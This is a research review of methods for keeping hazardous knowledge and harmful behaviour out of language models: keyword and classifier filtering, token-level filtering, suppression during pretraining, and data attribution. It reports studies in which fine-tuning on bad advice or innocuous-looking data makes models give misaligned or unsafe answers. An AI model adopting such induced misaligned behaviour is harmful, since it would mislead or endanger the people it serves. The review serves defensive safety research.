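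Even high coverage is not enough for a very widely repeated fact. If 1,000 documents state the fact, a filter with 98 percent coverage misses about twenty of them, and the model still recalls it with a probability of 0.998. Topic filtering therefore works much better for specialised knowledge, which relatively few documents contain, than for common knowledge. Real misses would also cluster, for instance in languages the word list doesn't cover, instead of falling at random. The 98 percent figure comes from scientific papers, rewritten versions of them and a sample of web pages, so coverage of the whole web could be lower.

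Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and find that filtering seems to work better when it removes a broader area of knowledge. Filtering out an entire field of science or engineering has produced durable results, but filtering out a narrower scientific topic has not. One possible reason is that text on neighbouring topics lets the model infer or quickly relearn what is missing. They also cite OpenAI's gpt-oss models as a case where filtering was ineffective, but developers disclose so little about their filters that it is hard to say why.

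Filtering has also done little to stop models from producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tone or a willingness to comply from almost any text. They tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents with deliberately false biology, but found no clear benefit. Some of these documents raised scores on proxy questions, perhaps by making the model more familiar with the vocabulary.

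It is still unclear how much of a filtered subject a model can reconstruct from harmless text. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but notes that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice for biological models, but leaves open whether the findings from language models apply to them.

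### What a broad filter throws away

The same breadth removes much harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. Only 44 to 58 percent of the labelled documents that the word list flagged contained proxy knowledge, and the share in the web corpus is probably much lower. When the researchers required a classifier score of at least one half, the word list and classifier together removed only 0.94 percent of the web documents. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted were probably harmless.

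Adding the classifier reduces such mistakes but does not prevent them. The researchers set its threshold very low, at about 0.01, and random samples of what it then removed include:

- a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic
- an encyclopaedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer
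- a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring

A model can learn about oil prices from other text. The loss is more serious for medicine and public health, because the samples also include papers on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and lung transplants. A model trained without such papers may be less useful to a doctor, yet its scores on the general tests would barely drop. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

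Even a perfectly accurate filter would remove some knowledge that is useful for defence as well as attack. Li and colleagues warn that removing security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They propose offering the restricted model to the public and an unrestricted one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single model. The model keeps the knowledge but learns to use it only after a special marker, which the developer's servers insert, and to refuse without it. Both arrangements depend on the developer controlling access, so neither would protect a model that anyone can download and modify.

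### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Much of the waste comes from deleting a whole document because of a few sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge, especially biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

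The method needs a label for every token, which would take people far too long to provide. Rathi and Radford got the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They proceeded as follows:

1. A language model wrote a short description of each feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, and another picked out those about medicine. About 600 remained after the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions.
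2. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, at four standard deviations above the mean.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted if it activated any of the features at all. Repeating this step extended the label from single words to phrases, so that "insert the catheter" could be labelled as a whole.
4. The researchers trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and used it on the whole corpus.

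The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. Loss masking lets the model read them but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

A long article on greenhouse farming might contain one sentence about food poisoning. A document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove only the sentence. To test whether this helps, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering between 3 and 50 percent of the tokens out of the training data. When the two approaches made a model equally bad at predicting medical text, the token filter did less damage to its predictions of biology text.

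Token removal's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

The 7,000-fold figure is probably less exact than it looks. If the training text grew in proportion to the model, the largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the estimate may depend on extrapolating to models smaller than any tested. The figure also measures how well a model predicts text, which can differ from how much knowledge it contains. But the other tests also showed a large effect. Both kinds of filter reduced accuracy on two medical exams to about chance, and token filtering made answers to everyday health questions much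 worse. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Accuracy in biology fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected.

Token removal also made it easier to train the model to decline medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary requests. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model learns to distinguish text it was trained on from other text, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

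### When the labels are wrong

Even the best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11 percent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors made less and less difference.

Developers can partly compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, which removes nearly all the medical text but also a good deal of other text. They can then use more compute to train a model large enough to learn the other subjects from what is left. This worked better as the models grew, but it still lowered general performance.

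Labels can also be coarse. When the researchers labelled whole sentences or documents and applied each label to every token in the text, the token classifier filtered only slightly less well. Unlike a document classifier, a token classifier could even improve on the poor labels it learned from.

All these labels describe what a token is about, but a developer would ideally remove the tokens that contribute most to the unwanted ability. Rathi and Radford suggest that future work use attribution scores to choose those tokens. Researchers can check such scores against the effect of an actual removal by using the released *Deep Ignorance* models, which were trained with and without the filtered text.

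They also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Casper and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the documents their filter removed as examples of what the model should not learn, instead of discarding them all, as is usual. They also used medicine as the stand-in subject and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. Their filter removed the most medical documents, up to 20 percent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

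Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here ordinary training resumes after each step, which probably repairs much of the unintended damage. Glarou and Jaggi compared ascent with six more elaborate objectives in their smallest model, and ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability.

They then measured how much medical text each model needed in further training before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for the largest models. The loss columns show how much worse each model was, before this further training, than an unfiltered one at predicting the correct answers to test questions.

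| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

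Suppression during pretraining multiplied the required text by 20 and damaged biology only slightly more than filtering alone did. The multiple was about 3 for the smallest model, so the benefit grew with model size. Applying RMU after pretraining had a much smaller effect, although it used the same number of medical tokens.

All these amounts are small in absolute terms. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of what the model had trained on. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to 300 million tokens, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the studies measure different things and their models differ in size and subject. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and common terms, long before it can answer specialised questions.

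Suppression makes classifier errors more harmful. When the filter wrongly removes a biology article, the model fails to learn from it, and if the article also enters the suppression set, the model is trained against it. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of the classifier, and they pretrained each model only once.

### Filters as tools of censorship

Filtering can remove politically inconvenient subjects just as well as dangerous ones. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, make this objection to safety methods in general. They regard pretraining filters as the hardest method to misuse, because a censor would need a great deal of compute and control of the whole training process. But they also regard filtering as the method with the deepest effect. If a historical event is missing from the training data, the model has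 no hidden knowledge of it that a prompt could bring out. This durability makes filtering attractive for safety, and would therefore also make it attractive to a censor.

According to press reports from 2024, Chinese AI companies already compile keywords for politically "problematic" material and filter it out of their data, while state bodies build approved training collections. The effects of censorship can also spread unintentionally. Studies have found that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available text in that script has passed through state censorship.

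The strongest reply is that censors don't depend on safety research. A government can ban a foreign model, as China has done, or order companies to block certain answers. The keyword filtering in those reports also predates *Deep Ignorance* by about a year, so halting the research would give up a useful safeguard without doing much to hinder a determined censor. Ball and Hackemann themselves acknowledge that censors have other means, and they do not call for the research to stop.

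The reply is weaker when classifiers are better. A keyword list can remove mentions of an event, but a good classifier could remove a viewpoint however people express it, and this research improves such classifiers. Legal protection helps in countries with independent courts, though Ball and Hackemann note that in the United States, free-speech law might even protect a private company that slants its own model.

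They recommend openness about training data, at least with independent auditors, and competition among models so that users have alternatives. Openness is difficult when the subject is hazardous, because a complete record of what a filter removed would also show people where to find the material. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the documents they filtered out. An auditor with confidential access could still check a sample of those documents for political material.

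## Document tracing compared with topic classifiers

A good topic classifier already finds most documents on an unwanted subject, so attribution is worth adding only if it improves the choice of text to remove. Attribution estimates how a document affected the model, whereas a classifier predicts what the document is about. In principle, attribution could therefore find documents that seem harmless but help the model learn the unwanted knowledge. It could also avoid removing harmless documents that a classifier would flag as dangerous.

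Document tracing can also require less preparation than a topic classifier. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) argues that tracing needs no predefined list of unsafe categories and no extra classifier training. But tracing still needs examples of what the developer wants to remove, and the scores can depend heavily on those examples.

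Nearly all the direct comparisons between document tracing and topic classifiers concern behaviours, such as toxic language or harmful advice. They are only indirect evidence about facts, which usually have fewer sources in the training data.

### Documents that look harmless

Attribution's clearest potential advantage over topic classifiers is in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. For example, researchers train one model to prefer dogs and have it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists names dogs as its favourite animal more often. A topic classifier would find nothing to remove because the lists don't mention dogs.

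In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested whether gradient-based scores could find the responsible lists, using three models and three animals for each. With Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, training on the 30 percent of lists that EK-FAC ranked highest had the full effect of training on the whole data set. With elephants, the ranking was much less effective. In three of the nine model-animal combinations, training on the highest-ranked tenth of the lists had no clearly different effect from training on the lowest-ranked tenth. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

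EK-FAC was more reliable at ranking single tokens, but a competing method usually did better. That method finds the tokens where the outputs of models with different favourite animals diverge. A developer who didn't know which trait to look for would have no such models to compare.

Ordinary instruction data can also have effects that are not apparent from its content. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common instruction set, made Qwen2.5 much less safe but had no obvious effect on Llama 3. A classifier that reads only the text would give each example the same label for both models. Removing the riskiest 20 percent of examples reduced the loss of safety. However, the most effective methods scored examples using the model's internal representations, so a developer may be able to account for differences between models without computing influence scores.

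A document on a related subject could supply one step in inferring a hazardous fact. This is a more realistic worry than the fact being hidden in lists of numbers, which is unlikely. No one appears to have shown that attribution finds these related documents in a pretraining corpus better than a broad classifier does.

### Documents that look dangerous

The *DATE-LM* benchmark tests whether attribution avoids flagging harmless documents that look dangerous. It mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chats. A harder version also includes 66 to 121 examples in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request. A method that accurately measures each example's effect on the model should leave the refusals in place, because training on them encourages the opposite of the unwanted behaviour.

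The table shows how well several methods ranked the unsafe examples above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking. WildGuard and Llama Guard are language models trained to recognise harmful requests and answers.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LESS, using Pythia-1B | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| LESS, using Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
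| EK-FAC, using Llama-3.2-1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The refusals barely affected the classifiers, but the attribution methods wrongly flagged many of them as unsafe examples. The researchers attribute these errors to similarities in style. In this case, at least, the classifiers were much better at avoiding false flags on harmless text.

Retraining gave a different result. In the version without refusals, the researchers removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and fine-tuned again, using three models and three sets of unsafe examples. LESS led to fewer answers with the worst safety rating than WildGuard did in all nine comparisons. On average, 41 percent of answers got that rating with LESS and 49 percent with WildGuard, compared with 50 percent when training included all the unsafe examples and 40 percent when it included none. Removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest therefore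 did almost as much as removing all the unsafe ones.

These averages cover repeated answers, not repeated training runs, and the results are noisy. For Pythia-1B, removing the documents WildGuard selected appeared to increase unsafe answers on two of the three sets. But the pattern matches the fact-removal tests, where BM25 found more of the documents that state a fact, while removing the documents selected by gradient methods caused more forgetting.

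### Bergson's biosecurity experiment

The closest test on hazardous knowledge used the attribution library Bergson. Quirke and colleagues started with the *Deep Ignorance* model pretrained with the strong filter. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85 percent from the text that accompanies WMDP for unlearning and the rest from the model's ordinary training mix.

They then used MAGIC to estimate how each token affected the model's performance on WMDP's biology questions, excluding questions that a model can answer from the options alone. They removed the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens, about 13 million, and fine-tuned again. The evaluation loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed the same share of tokens at random.

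Removing the documents MAGIC chose therefore had about 21 times the effect of random removal, but the effect was still small. A rise of 0.062 in the loss on an answer multiplies the answer's probability by 0.94, which would lower a probability of 40 percent to about 37.6 percent. The remaining 90 percent of the tokens presumably contained much of the same material.

Random removal is also a weak baseline. Most of the text was on the subject, so both random removal and MAGIC deleted mainly relevant text, and MAGIC was better at identifying which parts mattered. A token classifier like Rathi and Radford's might also have picked out the technical terms and left the ordinary words around them. The experiment did not include a classifier, so it cannot show whether MAGIC or a classifier would do better.

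The questions were also used to help choose the tokens, so the effect might be smaller on new questions about the same subject. The test used fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, where MAGIC could follow the whole process, so it does not show that attribution could keep a model from learning the subject during pretraining.

### Classifiers and attribution on harmful behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2026, researchers produced this effect by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary chats. They then removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again. The judge in the table is a language model that reads and scores each example. The probe is a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity.

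| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing documents chosen by EK-FAC was barely better than removing random ones, while removing those chosen by the judge eliminated the behaviour. This setting favours the judge because a reader can easily recognise the harmful examples.

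The same researchers then tried to remove broad habits that OLMo 3 7B showed after instruction training, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed 10 or 25 percent of about 25,000 training examples. For most habits, neither the judge nor any attribution method worked reliably better than removing examples at random. Refusing requests was the main exception. A model trained only on coding problems picked up many of the same habits, so instruction training may mostly bring out habits that the model had already learned. Facts in the FTRACE-TREX tests may have survived deletion for a similar reason.

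Influence scores did better in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, where Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used data sets made up entirely of bad advice. They trained 12 models for each filter, so their averages are more reliable than those in most of these studies. OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time after training on bad career advice. The table shows approximate rates after they removed a fifth of the examples.

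| Examples removed | EK-FAC | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked 20% | 40% | No significant change |
| Lowest-ranked 20% | Almost 55% | 47% |

WildGuard labelled every example harmful, so it could rank them only by its confidence in that label. EK-FAC was better at identifying which harmful examples had the most effect. In tests on ten other models, using a faster gradient method, influence scores also separated the examples better than WildGuard did for most of the models.

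Paulo and colleagues then mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard now separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random bad example above a random good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Both methods changed the misalignment rate by similar amounts, but EK-FAC did slightly better even though it removed fewer bad examples. Attribution therefore seems more useful for ranking documents that a classifier has already flagged than for finding them.

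### A comparison in pretraining

Pretraining comparisons are rarer. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on one billion tokens of web text and measured how toxic the models' output was. The table shows results for a model with 160 million parameters. Lower perplexity is better.

| Change to training | Reduction in toxicity | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
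| Remove the most influential 10% of documents or fewer | At most 10% | – |
| Remove the most influential half of documents | 33% | 21% worse |
| Replace documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 39% | 1% better |
| Penalise selected influential tokens (IF-Guide) | 82% | 4% worse |

Removing documents by their ordinary influence scores was clearly worse than using a classifier. The classifier had an advantage, though, because the researchers also used it to measure toxicity.

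IF-Guide works much better than ordinary influence scores, but it changes the training as well as the scores. It subtracts each token's influence on harmless text, favours documents with many high-scoring tokens, and trains the model to avoid the selected tokens, which make up only 2 percent of the corpus. Perplexity was 29 percent worse for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Much of IF-Guide's benefit may come from the penalty. Glarou and Jaggi also achieved a large improvement by training a model against removed documents, which they chose with a classifier. A fair comparison of tracing and classifiers would penalise the same number of tokens chosen by each method.

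### How much the scores depend on the questions and the model

Attribution scores depend on which outputs the developer traces. In one *DATE-LM* test, LESS scored 0.72 when the researchers used the data set's own unsafe answers as the target, but only 0.006 when they used unsafe answers written by the model. Weckbecker and colleagues found that one-word answers naming the animal gave a stronger signal than longer answers.

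The choice of questions does not always matter this much. Paulo and colleagues got almost the same results with half of their 44 questions as with all of them. This is encouraging for broad behaviours, but a question about one hazardous fact may be little help in finding the documents that teach another. A developer would have to write questions that cover the whole subject, which requires knowing what the model might have learned.

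The rankings also vary between models. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different random seeds, the rank correlations between influence scores were 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, they were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for the other subjects. Filtering usually worked less well with scores from another model. A topic label stays just as valid for the developer's next model.

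In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried to make attribution less dependent on the wording of a single question by measuring each training example's influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as malice. This worked better than standard influence functions at removing examples that cause emergent misalignment. A much simpler method, which only checks how strongly an example activates that direction, was often competitive. But it sometimes failed completely when the training examples, such as mathematics problems with mistakes, were on a subject far from that of the test.

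### Computing costs

Kowal and colleagues found that influence functions took 1,161 seconds on 1,000 examples, excluding the time to estimate the curvature matrix, while the simple activation check took 57 seconds. In *DATE-LM*, scoring about 10,000 chats for a 1-billion-parameter model took 12 GPU-hours with EK-FAC and 2.5 with LESS. Fine-tuning the model took about 4 GPU-hours.

Coalson and colleagues report that scoring a billion pretraining tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one H100 GPU. Using a smaller model and lower numerical precision cut this to 7.5 hours, and the resulting scores were about as effective at reducing toxicity. The table applies these rates to the 550 billion tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*. The estimates are rough because the hardware and software differed.

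| Task, for 550 billion tokens | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Word list and classifier | About 120 |
| EK-FAC with a 160-million-parameter model | About 170 |
| EK-FAC with a 1-billion-parameter model, without shortcuts | About 3,300 |
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model once | About 650 |

Attribution may therefore be practical with a small model. But the classifier's figure includes a lot of idle GPU time, so a better-organised filter would widen the gap. MAGIC would take more compute than training the model, because its first stage alone is a full training run.

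Attribution also takes more compute as the number of questions grows, unless the developer averages them into one target. *Influcoder* (2026) describes a way to reduce the compute needed by training a small model to imitate influence rankings. This model resembles a classifier, but it learns from estimated effects instead of topic labels. Classifiers can take a lot of compute too. In the OLMo 3 experiment, having a language model read and score every example took more compute than EK-FAC.

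### Missed documents and wrongly removed ones

The better method also depends on which mistakes matter more. Let $p$ be the probability that a document teaches the unwanted knowledge, $M$ the harm of keeping it if it does, and $W$ the harm of removing it if it does not. Removing the document is the better choice when

$$pM>(1-p)W,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{W}{M+W}.$$

If a missed document does 99 times as much harm as a wrongly removed one, the developer should remove any document whose probability of needing removal is above 0.01. O'Brien and colleagues used about this threshold for their classifier. An influence score is not a probability, so a developer would need further tests to choose a cutoff this way.

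The harm done by missing a document also depends on which other documents remain. In the earlier example of twenty documents that state one fact, the first document a filter misses raises the model's recall of the fact by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, but the twentieth adds almost nothing. A method that finds only the most influential documents therefore achieves little, however precise it is.

For hazardous knowledge, this favours a broad classifier, unless the classifier wrongly removes a rare source, such as the only paper on a treatment for an uncommon disease. Attribution might help a developer keep such papers if it could show that they contribute nothing to the hazardous knowledge, but its errors with refusals are a reason for caution.

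The trade-off is different when the aim is to remove one harmless but unwanted fact. Missing a document may then be only a nuisance, and deleting every document on the subject would be excessive.

### A head-to-head experiment

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should have to beat less compute-intensive methods on new data when total compute, including scoring, is equal. They also want tests in formats not used in the scoring, and limits, set in advance, on damage to other abilities. Their proposal concerns choosing better training data, but the same conditions suit a test of document removal.

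Such a test could use the setup of Glarou and Jaggi, with medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the closest subject to keep. Researchers would pretrain models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. They would replace all removed text with other text that passed the same filter, so that every model trains on the same amount of text.

| Version of the corpus | How to choose the text to remove | What it tests |
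|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Remove nothing | What the model normally learns |
| Random | Choose documents at random | The effect of changing the text |
| Classifier | Take the documents most likely to be medical | Topic filtering alone |
| Attribution | Take the documents with the most influence on medical answers | Influence scores alone |
| Merged lists | Take the next document from each list in turn | Whether attribution finds documents the classifier misses |
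| Shortlist | Let the classifier choose twice the budget, then remove the more influential half | Whether attribution spares harmless documents |

The five filtered versions should remove equal numbers of tokens. Testing removals of both 5 and 10 percent would show whether the best filtering method depends on how much is removed. With the unfiltered corpus, that makes 11 corpora, and training three models on each would take 33 runs.

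Researchers should also plant invented facts, so that they know every source. Some could be medical facts in medical articles, some medical facts mentioned in passing in travel or cooking articles, and some harmless facts in medical articles, such as who founded a hospital. Medical facts the model still recalled would show what each filter missed, and harmless facts it could not recall would show what the filter removed by mistake.

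Only half of the planted medical facts should appear in the questions used for scoring. The final test would cover both halves, using new wording for every question. Results on the omitted half matter most for hazardous subjects, where a developer cannot list every fact in advance. Researchers should also measure each model's loss on biology and other subjects, and how much medical text it needs to relearn what the filter removed.

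The 33 runs would take about 100 GPU-days and cost roughly $7,500 at $3 per GPU-hour, based on the 1.6-billion-parameter run that took eight GPU-days. Scoring the corpus with a small model would add about 7 GPU-days. Scoring it with a 1-billion-parameter model and no shortcuts would add about 140 GPU-days, more than all the training. To keep total compute equal, researchers could put the difference toward a larger classifier or toward labelling more of its training examples.

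Attribution would be worth adding to the classifier if the merged lists or the shortlist reduced the model's medical knowledge more than the classifier alone did, without doing more damage to its knowledge of biology or the harmless facts. The difference would have to be larger than the variation between runs. If attribution helped only with the facts used for scoring, it would be useful for removing known facts but would add little to a filter for a hazardous subject.
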